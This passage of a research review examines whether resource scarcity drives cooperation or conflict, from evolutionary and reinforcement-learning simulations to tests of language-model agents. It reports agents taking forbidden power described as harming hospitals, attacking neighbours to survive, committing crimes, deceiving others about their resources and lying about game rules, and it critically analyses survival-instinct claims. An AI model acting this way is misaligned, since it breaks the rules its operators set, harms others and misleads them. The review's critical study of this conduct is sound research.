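An invented example shows why. A hare provides 1 unit of energy and takes 15 steps to find, while a stag provides 3 units to each partner and takes 25 steps. If hunters lose 0.05 units per step, a hare feeds a hunter for 20 steps, long enough to find another. If they lose 0.1, a hare lasts only 10 steps and the hare hunter starves, but a stag lasts 30 steps, so stag hunters survive. They also benefit from the hare hunters' deaths, because they meet fewer partners who won't hunt stag. In mild conditions, the hare hunters survive and keep wasting the stag hunters' time.

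When Ibbotson and colleagues let stag hunters ask about a partner's intentions before committing, the stag hunters did at least as well as hare hunters in almost every condition and could survive a loss of 0.12. Poor coordination was therefore a good part of the reason cooperation failed in mild conditions.

The researchers also had 132 people play the game online. The less energy players had left, the more likely they were to switch from hares to stags, especially in harsher conditions. The instructions described a hare as a guaranteed 100 calories and a stag as a 50% chance of 200, so both averaged 100. A player about to starve may have chosen the stag as a gamble, as many hungry animals do, so this is weak evidence that hunger makes people want to cooperate.

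Sharing food can similarly protect against bad luck. In *Environmental adversity and uncertainty favour cooperation*, simulated populations of about 1,500 agents became more cooperative as their resources became more uncertain, although that comparison covers only populations that survived. *Emergence and Evolution of Cooperation Under Resource Pressure* models hunter-gatherers and describes three regimes that depend on the amount of food relative to population size. Under moderate stress, agents came to share whatever they didn't strictly need to survive. Because this kind of sharing requires a surplus, there is no reason to expect it to keep increasing as food runs out.

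### Following others and leaving food behind

When food is scarce, agents may move towards others without helping them. Bennati (2016), in *On the Role of Collective Sensing and Evolution in Group Formation*, simulated foragers that could detect food only in their own square but could see other foragers eating nearby. At first, at least 150 of the 400 squares held food, and the foragers evolved to wander more or less at random. After Bennati cut the number of food sources to five, they evolved to move towards others that were eating.

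When a field has only five food sources, knowing where one is helps a forager so much that it does better to join the crowd, even though it must then compete for the food. The robots in Lausanne approached one another's lights for the same reason. This grouping isn't cooperation, because the forager that found the food gains nothing from its followers, who only make the food run out sooner.

The attraction can also depend on how hungry an agent is. Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025), in *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, evolved a controller for foragers that share a food patch equally with any others on it. They then tested ten foragers in an arena without food, holding their reserves at various fixed levels. The foragers clustered more closely when their reserves were lower.

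Two of the 40 internal values in the controller tracked the forager's reserves. When the researchers set these two values as if reserves were low, a forager with 30 units in store reached a stationary neighbour after 627 steps, compared with 8,476 steps when they left the values alone. Foragers learned in training to seek company when hungry, but their current reserves triggered the behaviour.

Restraint is closer to real cooperation. In *Evolution of Altruism and Spatial Dispersion*, Montanier and Bredeche studied 100 simulated robots that could eat all or part of a food item worth 50 units of energy. The more a robot ate, the longer the item took to grow back; leaving 5 units shortened the wait by a tenth. The robots passed copies of their controllers to robots they came near, so a controller spread if it kept its robot alive and moving around, with no score to maximise.

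When food grew back quickly, the robots evolved to leave none. When the researchers began to slow the regrowth, the robots evolved to be more restrained, and the amount they left rose abruptly to about 5 units. It then stayed close to that level even as food became scarcer. This was probably too little in the harshest conditions that populations could still survive, because populations that the researchers forced to leave 40 units in those conditions outlasted those forced to leave 5.

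An earlier experiment, Montanier and Bredeche's *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons*, compared 16 fixed regrowth times, running each 600 times. Robots began to leave food when a fully eaten item took 100 steps to regrow, and again the amount they left didn't rise steadily with the delay. Robots lived for 400 steps, so they might have come back to eat some of what they had left, and part of this apparent altruism could be self-interest. When robots preferred to adopt controllers similar to their own, which makes neighbours more closely related, they left about twice as much food. However, fewer of them stayed active, so a more restrained population isn't necessarily better off.

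Montanier and Bredeche also cite a 2010 experiment by Connelly, Beckmann and McKinley in which cooperation instead evolved when resources were abundant. Helping uses resources, just as attacking does, and a starving agent may have too few for either.

### Social and aggressive robots in one arena

Two theories about human evolution make opposite predictions about scarcity. In one, reliable plenty made early humans more sociable because they had less to fight over. In the other, hardship did so because groups needed each other's help. *Pros and cons of sociality across ecological niches* (Miletitch, Cambier and colleagues, September 2026) compared the two conditions using 50 simulated robots, 25 in each of two nests.

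The robots carried food items home from two sources. In the abundant condition, a new item appeared almost as soon as a robot took one. In the scarce condition, each source produced only about 50 new items in a 10,000-second run, so the two sources together produced about two per robot. The food at each source lay in a single spot, in a loose cluster, or scattered across the arena. The researchers ran every combination 100 times.

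When two robots met, they could exchange a made-up word. The words carried no information about food and only showed whether the two robots had come to share a vocabulary. A robot could also refuse, which drove the other back to its nest. Social robots started with a 90% chance of accepting an exchange, and aggressive robots with a 10% chance. Each robot then adjusted its chance separately for each partner, raising it when both knew the word and lowering it when they didn't.

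Social robots usually collected more at the beginning, whether food was abundant or scarce, because they didn't keep sending each other home. When food was scarce, this head start let them collect much of it before anyone guarded it. If both nests were social, they also kept an advantage when food was abundant. Where food was scarce and either clustered or scattered, the two types ended up about equal, because both could collect food faster than it came back.

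The results changed when a social nest shared the arena with an aggressive one. The aggressive robots mostly met their own nestmates, learned the same word and came to tolerate each other. They could then forage as freely as the social robots, but they still drove outsiders away, so they could keep a territory to themselves, especially when food was scarce and lay in a single spot that was easy to guard. Even when food was abundant, social robots had a lasting advantage only if there were no aggressive rivals.

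This is evidence against a simple link between hardship and friendliness, though the setup limits how strong it is. The researchers assigned each nest its level of sociality, and robots neither starved nor reproduced, so the study measures which type collected more food but can't show which would evolve. Robots also lost nothing by driving another robot away, and doing so didn't make them less tolerant of each other later. Miletitch and colleagues point out that if it had, the aggressive robots might never have come to tolerate even their nestmates. The territories would also have disappeared eventually, because once all 50 robots shared a word, every exchange would succeed and the aggressive robots would gradually accept everyone.

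### Three questions about an environment

Whether a shortage leads to fighting depends on what it changes for the agents. Three questions account for most of these results:

1. Does removing a rival raise my intake?
2. Does a partner raise it?
3. Can a starving agent afford to attack?

Imagine three orchards where apples are equally scarce. Each has two agents and two apples a day, and each agent could use two. In the first, one agent can pick everything alone and attacks are free, so removing the rival raises an agent's intake from one apple to two. In the second, most of the apples hang where only two agents working together can reach them, so removing the other agent cuts an agent's intake from one apple to half an apple. The third is like the first, except that an attack uses up two apples, which the attacker must already have, so an agent that eats its one apple every day can never attack.

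The experiments differ in the same ways:

| Environment | Does removing or robbing a rival pay? | Does a partner help? | Can a starving agent attack? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, few apples | Yes | No | Yes | Many attacks |
| Gathering, many apples | No | No | Yes | Few attacks |
| Requejo and Camacho's model, plentiful resources | Often | No | No, but few are starving | Attackers take over |
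| Requejo and Camacho's model, scarce resources | Less often | No | No, and many are starving | Passive agents survive |
| Ibbotson and colleagues' hunt, harsh conditions | No way to attack | Yes | No way to attack | Joint hunters survive |
| Miletitch and colleagues' mixed nests, scarce food in one spot | Yes, if it is an outsider | Yes, if nestmates tolerate each other | Yes | Aggressive robots hold territory |

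Scarcity changes agents' incentives differently in each case. In Gathering, no apples are left over, so a rival's share becomes worth taking. In Requejo and Camacho's model, scarcity leaves attackers without the resources to attack and their victims with little to take. In the stag hunt, it makes a partner necessary because hares no longer provide enough to live on. The wolves in Wolfpack had a reason to stay together even without scarcity, since each got a larger reward for a joint capture.

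Cooperation and conflict can grow together when an agent gains resources both from having a partner and from removing a rival. The aggressive robots did best once they tolerated their nestmates and kept everyone else out, so a nest observed on its own would have looked peaceful.

For agents that evolve, an agent's own intake has to include what its relatives get. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) found that simulated parents evolved to feed their young more in environments where infants had more trouble surviving alone.

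The questions are about incentives, so they can't be used to predict whether agents will discover which behaviour earns the most reward. Yasir and colleagues' agents would have earned far more by hunting the stag together, but they mostly settled for plants when the stag moved at random. The questions also came after the results they explain, and it is easy to find a pattern in past experiments. A better test would be to predict the outcome of a new experiment.

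Testing this in Gathering would need only one new rule, that removing a rival uses up some of the attacker's apples. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a removal gained the attacker 4.5 apples when the supply was 0.1 apples per step and 0.9 of an apple when it was 0.02. If each removal used up three apples, the attacker would still gain 1.5 apples at the higher supply but would lose 2.1 at the lower one. An attack would bring a net gain only when the supply was between about 0.07 and 0.31 apples per step. Agents trained under this rule should fight most at intermediate supplies and leave each other alone in the poorest and richest orchards. If agents in the poorest orchard still fought most, the apples used up in an attack would matter less to learning agents than Requejo and Camacho's model suggests.

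## How language-model agents behave when resources run short

Tests that describe a shortage to an already trained language model can show only how the situation affects its behavior, not how training under scarcity would. Researchers have run such tests in simulated fisheries, power shortages, job markets and towns. Some models attacked or broke rules when supplies ran low. Others did so even when supplies were plentiful, and some never did.

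### Fishing in GovSim

Much of this work starts from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues released in 2024. *Theory of Scene* (2026) lists its rules. Agents share a pool of up to 100 units for at most 12 rounds, and in each round they all decide at once how much to take. Whatever they leave doubles, up to 100, and the pool collapses if it falls below five. The same rules apply whether the pool is a lake of fish, a pasture or a river that factories share. Five agents can take ten fish each in every round, because the 50 they leave double to 100. If each takes 20 in the first round, they empty the lake.

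Few models in the 2024 tests sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of taking too much. But agents in GovSim start with plenty, so the original game doesn't show how they respond to a shortage they didn't cause.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, added such a shortage and tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Each of five agents now needed seven fish per round, and it dropped out for good if its catch and savings couldn't cover that. There were 40 runs at each of three levels of supply:

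| Capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch per round | Fish the five agents need | Runs that lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% |
| Falls to 65 | 35 on average, 32.5 at the end | 35 | 5% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 at the end | 35 | 0% |

These models failed almost half the time even when there were fish to spare. The drop in the other two rows doesn't show that shortage made them greedier. A catch of 28 feeds only four agents, so in the last condition at least one agent starves however well the group behaves, unless the group has saved enough fish beforehand.

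Votes are better evidence about behaviour. In a second version of the game, agents could write and vote on laws, including laws that expelled a member. Rehm then asked the models to vote on one expulsion law under each level of supply. They accepted their own removal 4% of the time when fish were plentiful, 8% when supply was tight and 34% when there weren't enough fish to feed everyone.

Shortage also made agents more willing to expel members in general. Rehm compared a law that would remove a member in a later round with a matching law that would raise the same member's catch limit. When fish were plentiful, the removal law got 23 percentage points less support. In the worst shortage, the two laws got about equal support. However, agents usually voted no when the ballot named a member to be removed immediately.

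Extra resources made expulsion almost unnecessary. With the lowest supply, only one of 40 groups that could make laws avoided starvation. When Rehm gave the group a treasury of 100 units at the start, 11 did. Ten of those 11 kept all five members, and agents almost stopped proposing expulsions. When Rehm let the agents reason at greater length, 11 groups also avoided starvation, but all of them had expelled somebody. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point to other experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably bring cooperation.

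### Killing a neighbour for energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), the study closest to Gathering, put eight models into a version of Sugarscape. Agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid, where moving used two units of energy and standing still used one. A food source gave 50 units. Agents could share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take what it had. The researchers gave them no goal, but told them that they would die if their energy ran out and that they could "attack and kill" others.

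For the harshest test, the researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The last column shows what happened when they added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game:

| Model | Attacked | Shared energy | Attacked when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
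| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An agent that killed its neighbour immediately could gain at most 20 units, enough to stand still for another 20 steps. That would help only if food appeared later. It never did, but the agents could not have known that.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their results don't support this very well. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The samples also seem to have been very small. The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but all the percentages are consistent with six per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and one of six with it (p = 0.08, Fisher's exact test).

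How much scarcity contributed to the attacks is also unclear. In longer runs with up to 60 agents, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes attacked even when food was available, though GPT-4o did so only occasionally and often shared. But those runs also differed from the two-agent test in the number of agents and what they could do. The researchers didn't repeat the two-agent test with plenty of food, so there is no comparable rate for GPT-4o's 83%.

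### Taking power from a hospital

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, varied the supply while keeping everything else nearly the same. Four copies of a model tried to survive for 13 turns, using one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or give each other power. They could also take ten units at a time from a city grid, although they were told in the prompt that this was forbidden and directly harmed people by taking power from hospitals and homes.

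An agent needed 12.5 units to last the game. In the low-supply condition, each started with ten and the battery held another ten, so all four could survive if each drew exactly 2.5. In the other two conditions they started with 15 or 30 units each and needed nothing more. The researchers ran each of 11 models ten times per condition. These are the average numbers of times that a group of four tapped the grid:

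| Model | High supply | Medium supply | Low supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.2 | 13.4 | 14.4 |

Four of these models tapped the grid at least 18 times per game when they had over twice the power they needed, and even more often when supply was low. Mohammadi and Yavari found a statistically significant response to supply in five of the 11 models.

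For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B, most of the increase came between high and medium supply, when no agent yet needed extra power, so need can't explain that part. One possible cause is a "personal crisis" warning that appeared whenever an agent had fewer than five units left. An agent that started with 15 units and took nothing would see the warning near the end of the game, but one that started with 30 never would. The models may also have misjudged how much power they needed. In one log, a Gemini agent with 16 units and at most nine turns left called its power "dangerously low" and tapped the grid.

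In the low-supply condition, the Gemini group collected 360 units from 36 taps, although all four agents together needed only 50 for the whole game. This fits the definition of hoarding better than most of the evidence on stored resources, since the agents would never need the surplus. But the prompt described their main goal as surviving "by maintaining your personal power", which might lead a model to keep topping up.

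The best-behaved models didn't do well either. In the low-supply condition, Claude 3.5 Haiku's agents almost never drew power from the grid, but only 45% of them survived, because they failed to split the battery evenly. Agents rarely transferred power to each other, whichever model they ran on.

### Half as many jobs

Agents in the Energy Society, which Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, built, pay for their own thinking. Each of five small open-weight models earns energy by answering multiple-choice questions, worth 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty, and spends energy on every token it generates. The cost is:

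C = 0.015 × T × √S

A model with 4 billion parameters uses about 60 units of energy to generate 2,000 tokens, and a model with 9 billion uses about 90. An agent that runs out of energy stops working until another agent donates some to it.

The researchers cut the number of jobs on offer from 12 to six per round and ran each setting five times. When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three smaller models stayed active for all 30 rounds in both settings. The two larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average. Qwen3 8B's average fell from 14.0 rounds to 9.2 when there were fewer jobs, while Qwen3.5 9B's rose from 5.2 to 7.2. With so few runs and so much variation between them, either change could be due to chance.

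When the goal was the group's total energy, two of the smaller models became more efficient. Qwen3.5 4B's earnings rose from 0.86 to 1.28 units for every unit it spent, and it spent much less energy deciding what to do. Hansen and colleagues cautiously suggest that a shorter list of jobs was easier to choose from.

Six jobs for five agents is only a mild shortage. An agent can attempt only one job per round, so each could still have had a job to itself. Good jobs became scarce, since only two of the six were hard ones with the top reward. Agents chose the same job more often and had to split the pay, which resembles congestion more than deprivation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how these models would behave if some of them had no way to earn.

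The gap between larger and smaller models also comes partly from the rules. When the researchers deducted the same amount of energy per token for every model, no agent ran out, although the larger models still used the most energy.

Agents rarely sabotaged each other in a separate test where they could pay ten units to make a job worthless to whoever attempted it. Only Qwen3 8B did so, four times in total, and only when it was playing for itself. Sabotage also used up the agent's turn, so it gave up a chance to earn. The researchers ran this test only with 12 jobs per round, so the results don't show whether a shortage would make sabotage more common.

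### Crime in five simulated towns

The most widely reported experiment of this kind did not vary scarcity. Live Science covered it in September 2026 in *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, and the organisers describe it in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). They ran five towns, each with ten language-model agents, for 15 days. Agents needed credits to recharge their constantly falling energy. Each started with three and could earn more by winning its neighbours' votes for a grant. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but agents had tools for all three.

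Only the models differed between towns. A blog post about the same project, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, gives the number of crimes, and the paper gives the number of survivors:

| Model running the agents | Crimes | Agents alive after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| A mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

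All the Claude agents survived without committing any crimes, while the Grok agents committed 183 and were dead within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents died because they failed to do what was necessary to stay alive. These results don't fit the headline's claim that agents turned to crime "to survive".

Most crimes did not bring in resources. Of the 237 crimes the paper breaks down in the mixed town, 24 were thefts and the rest were arson and assaults. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237. The blog reports 352 crimes, and neither account explains the difference.

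The prompts may explain some of this violence. Agents also had a need for influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to satisfy it, though it noted that physical violence was criminal. The "conflict mediator" was instructed to manufacture conflict, including through physical confrontations, and the "intel specialist" was instructed to take what it could.

The Claude town had no recorded crime, but it had more confirmed cases of agents deceiving others about resources than any other town. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' messages against their accounts and found 18 such cases, typically of an agent begging for credits and claiming to have none.

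An agent's behavior may also depend on which other models share its town. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok town and 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no crimes in the all-Claude town and three in the mixed town. Each figure comes from a single representative run, and Emergence AI says it isn't making causal claims about the models.

### Model, supply or wording

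The studies measure different things, but within each one it is possible to compare how much the choice of model, the supply and the prompt changed the result:

| Study and measure | Difference between models | Effect of scarcity | Effect of changing a few sentences in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami: attack rate | 0% to 83% | No matching test with plentiful food | GPT-4o falls from 83% to 17% |
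| Mohammadi and Yavari: taps per game | 0.1 to 36.0 at low supply | A rise of 11.6 at most | Gemini 2.0 Flash falls from 36.0 to 8.5 |
| Hansen and colleagues: share of actions spent donating | 0% to 29% with a shared goal | A change of 6 points at most | Gemma4-E4B rises from 0% to 29% |
| Akkil and colleagues: crimes per town | 0 to 683 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rehm: votes for one's own removal | No range reported | Rises from 4% to 34% | 2.5% to 91% in the worst shortage |

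In studies that varied both the model and the supply of resources, the model usually mattered more. The best comparison is Mohammadi and Yavari's, which tested 11 models at three levels of supply. The largest effect of scarcity in their study was about a third of the gap between the most and least harmful models. A designer could reduce harmful behaviour more by replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Claude 3.5 Haiku than by tripling Gemini's starting power. Scarcity can still have a large effect on some decisions, as the votes in Rehm's study show.

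Small changes in wording had effects as large as either. When Mohammadi and Yavari added a few sentences telling agents that they felt guilty after tapping the grid and satisfied after sharing power, Gemini's taps in the low-supply condition fell by three quarters. Rehm's 91% came from adding a note about duty to the community, and the 2.5% from a note about self-interest. In the Energy Society, the altered sentence changed the agents' goal, so a large effect is less surprising there.

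When models behave differently in the same situation, the cause must be how their developers built or trained them. The large gaps between models are indirect evidence that training matters. They don't show that scarcity during training matters, because the models also differ in size, data and training methods, and developers rarely publish enough detail to separate the effects of each.

### Is the model acting out a story?

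People have written many stories in which starving characters turn on each other. An agent that reads "you will die" beside a list of actions that includes killing may simply continue such a story. Some of the messages that Masumori and Ikegami's agents sent before attacking read like fiction, such as "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." So does a diary entry by Mira, an agent in Emergence World that cast the deciding vote for its own removal and called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

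Masumori and Ikegami agree that the behaviour probably comes from human writing, but they think models have absorbed real survival habits from it. GPT-4o attacked much less when an added sentence said it was playing a game, which suggests to them that it had otherwise taken the threat seriously. But role-play would also produce this drop, since the added sentence turns a story about survival into one about a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often either way, which doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

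Another of their tests has a similar weakness. They asked agents to collect treasure beyond a poisoned area after warning them that stepping on poison would soon kill them. Three models that always obeyed when the path was safe obeyed only a third of the time when it was poisoned. The researchers interpret this as putting survival before the task, but an agent that cared only about the task also had a reason to hesitate, because dying would prevent it from collecting the treasure.

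Defenders of these studies can reply that the cause of the behavior may not matter in practice. A deployed agent, like the agents in the studies, may read that its credits are nearly gone, that its operator plans to shut it down, or that another agent needs its share to keep running. If such messages lead it to take what belongs to others, they lose the same amount whether or not it is playing a part.

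That reply is persuasive only if ordinary messages have the same effect as the dramatic ones in the experiments. A billing notice that 500 tokens remain is much less dramatic than a famine in which two agents face each other. If agents turn aggressive only when they read about death, a designer can remove most of the danger by avoiding such language, although other agents or users might still introduce it. Rewording won't help if any shortage makes agents aggressive.

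Three controls would help to tell these cases apart, and the studies have tried parts of each:

- **Neutral wording.** Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with "attack" or "attack and eliminate" in preliminary trials. They report similar behaviour but give no numbers, and they describe no change to the warning that agents would die.
- **No mention of death.** Rehm told some voters that an expelled agent would not survive and others that it would leave unharmed. The first note reduced support for expelling another agent by only 10 percentage points, and the second made little difference. A note requiring evidence and a prior warning reduced support by 28 points. So death mattered less than procedure here, but the notes concerned the victim's death and not the voter's own.
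- **Real task budgets.** Hansen and colleagues charge agents for the tokens they actually generate, and their agents "deactivate" instead of dying. But the prompt still makes survival the main motivation, and the jobs are quiz questions. They warn that different phrasing could change the results considerably.

None of these experiments varies the survival language and the supply together while keeping everything else fixed. That would take only four conditions. Suppose several agents share a quota of tokens for writing software, and each can take part of another's allowance. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

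| What the agents read | Take from others with a large quota | Take from others with a small quota | Effect of scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You will die when your energy runs out" | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| "Your session ends when your quota runs out" | 5% | 15% | 10 points |

In this case, 40 of the 50 points would depend on the survival language, and role-play would be a good explanation for most of the effect. If scarcity added 50 points in both rows, the effect would not depend on that language.

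Agents in the second row might still take tokens to finish their work, not to survive. To test this, a designer could give some of them tasks that they could complete within their own small allowance. If those agents left the others' tokens alone while agents with longer tasks took them, the motive would be finishing the work, and a designer could reduce the conflict by matching budgets to tasks.

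## Whether competitive habits outlast the environment that taught them

Language models facing the same shortage behave very differently from one another, so their training must matter. It is less clear whether training under competition would change their behavior, and whether the change would last. An agent that learned to attack in an orchard with little fruit might keep attacking in one with plenty, or it might stop at once, depending on what exactly it learned.

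### A habit, a rule or an aim

Suppose a Gathering agent trained with few apples and now attacks often. It may have learned a fixed habit of firing whenever a rival is in line, or a conditional rule, such as firing only when few apples are in view. Or it may have learned a general aim, such as getting more than the others, and may attack only because doing so serves that aim.

If the agent then moves to a rich orchard and all learning stops, its behaviour depends on what it learned before. In the earlier illustration with 0.6 apples per step, two peaceful agents collect 200 apples each, while an agent that keeps attacking a peaceful one collects 182 and leaves it 18. An agent with the fixed habit still attacks, so it collects 18 fewer apples than it would have by staying peaceful. An agent with the conditional rule does not attack, but one that aims to be ahead does, because it prefers a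 lead of 164 apples to a tie.

An agent that only wants as many apples as possible would stop attacking its rival once apples became plentiful, while an agent that wants more apples than its rival might continue. These two aims are hard to tell apart when apples are scarce. If one agent could pick the whole supply alone, nearly every apple it gains is one its rival loses, so both aims lead to the same attacks.

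| What training left behind | Trained in scarcity, moved to plenty | Trained in plenty, moved to scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | Keeps attacking | Keeps picking peacefully |
| Conditional rule | Stops while apples stay plentiful | Has no rule for shortage, so hard to predict |
| Aim to get more than others | Keeps attacking | Attacks, but training in plenty is unlikely to teach this aim |
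| Aim to get as much as possible | Stops | Starts attacking once it sees that this pays |

Moving the agent once is therefore not enough to identify what it learned. A rich orchard where the beam has no effect but agents can still block a gate would distinguish the first and third rows, because the habitual attacker would keep firing while the agent that wants to lead would block the gate. A poor orchard where each attack uses up more apples than it gains would distinguish the second and fourth rows, because only the agent with the rule would still attack.

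The original Gathering agents had very small networks, so "aim" probably overstates what they had. The word is more plausible for a language model that can reason about how to score.

A conditional rule can also depend on the wrong condition. In a poor orchard, bare ground, few apples and a nearby rival often occur together, and an agent may have learned to attack in response to any of them. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) covers over 100 sequences of training tasks, with the resulting agents tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It identifies salient features as one influence on how agents behave in those environments. If that holds for attacks, an agent might fire at the sight of a rival in any orchard, since a rival is easier to notice than slow regrowth.

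### Greed from ordinary training

Language models start with tendencies from human writing and later training, some of them cooperative. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) examined how ordinary reinforcement learning affects these tendencies. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models played three two-player games against copies of themselves, with each player learning from its own reward. One game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the choices renamed A and B to make it harder for the models to recognise. In another, the players divided hats, books and balls.

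The third game, Trust-and-Split, has ten coins per round. Each player holds a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and each coin is worth ten points to the player with the winning hand and one point to the other. The players exchange messages, then each asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their requests.

The pair does best by telling the truth and giving all ten coins to the player who values them more. One player then gets 100 points and the other none, so each averages 50 as the hands change. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

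In training, the models play several complete games with the same random events. A move becomes more likely if the reward that follows it is higher than the average at the same stage of the other games. All the models ended up greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they were honest about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

The loss of cooperation during training varied by game and model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model began above the greedy score and then lost that advantage. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models did better than greedy play for a while before collapsing, but the Llama and Gemma models had little cooperation to lose because they started badly and went straight to greedy play.

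### Rewarding a partner's gains

Piche and colleagues countered the greed with Advantage Alignment, the method that had trained the five cooperating copies in the Melting Pot orchard. Ordinary training scales each update by the player's own advantage, A¹ₜ. The modified method scales it by:

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

The sum covers all earlier moves k, with recent moves counting most, so it measures how well player 1 has been doing. A²ₜ is the partner's advantage from the current move, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the weight of the extra term.

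For example, let β and γ both be 1, and suppose a generous move has an advantage of −1 for player 1 and 3 for its partner. If player 1's earlier advantages add up to 2, the total is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, and training makes the generous move more likely. If they add up to −2, the total is −1 − 6 = −7, and the move becomes less likely. The agent learns to be generous when things have gone well for it and to stop when they haven't. It also practises against older versions of itself, which keeps it from adapting only to its latest copy.

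These are the average scores per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Training | With its own kind | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| The pair's total reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the pair's joint score did best with each other, but greedy partners exploited them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned a somewhat lower joint score but lost much less to greedy partners. But two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and all three runs on another model, Olmo 3, broke down into malformed output.

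Whether a model became greedy also depended on its partner. A model trained for its own reward against an unchanging GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it, sometimes by falsely insisting that scissors beat rock. When trained the same way against an unchanging Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate, because that partner punished greed. So an agent with selfish rewards can learn to exploit or to cooperate, even when the number of coins stays the same.

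These are clear effects of training, since the same model plays the same game differently afterwards. But Piche's group tested its agents only with new partners, not in a new game. A model that always asks for ten coins may do so out of habit or because it has inferred that asking for ten earns more.

### A lesson that carried over to Sugarscape

Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained Qwen3-14B without rewards and tested it in a new game. To produce the training data, a larger model, Kimi-K2, played 10,000 Red-Black Games, in which two teams of five discuss and vote on whether to cooperate with each other. The researchers kept the replies in which Kimi-K2 chose to cooperate and argued from the common good, and discarded those that reasoned about retaliation or only about results. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-14B to reproduce the replies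 they had kept.

Next, the researchers put 100 copies of the trained model into a version of Sugarscape with two foods, sugar and spice. Every agent needs both, but half the agents use up sugar faster and half use up spice faster, so they have to trade to survive. An agent can also agree to a trade and then break the agreement. A second population of 100 used the untrained model. Both populations received the same prompt, which cast them as exploiters who put self-interest first.

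The trained agents completed a trade in 91.5% of their encounters, compared with 21.6% for the untrained ones. Old age caused 85% of the trained agents' deaths and starvation caused the rest, while only 13% of the untrained agents' deaths were from old age.

This is good evidence that a social habit learned in a game can persist outside it, even when the prompt encourages the opposite. It is less clear whether the trained model became more cooperative or just better at reaching an agreement, because trade keeps both sides alive in Sugarscape, so a selfish agent would also benefit from making deals.

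Hsing and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning alone increased cooperation by training another copy of the model on ordinary reasoning problems. Teams made up entirely of such copies cooperated in 31% of Red-Black rounds, little more than the 24.8% for untrained teams, while teams trained on cooperative replies reached 95.6%. But the researchers didn't run this check in Sugarscape, where the doubt about trading skill arises. The Sugarscape agents also scored their own outlook from −1 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. The trained agents started at −0.8 and rose by only 0.046, so their outlook seems to have changed little.

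The same method can teach defection. When Hsing's group trained a model on arguments for defecting and placed it among copies of Llama 3.1 8B, cooperation in the Red-Black Game fell from 62% to 13%. The group does not report testing the defecting model in Sugarscape, which would have shown whether a competitive lesson carries over as well as a cooperative one.

### Habits kept in the record

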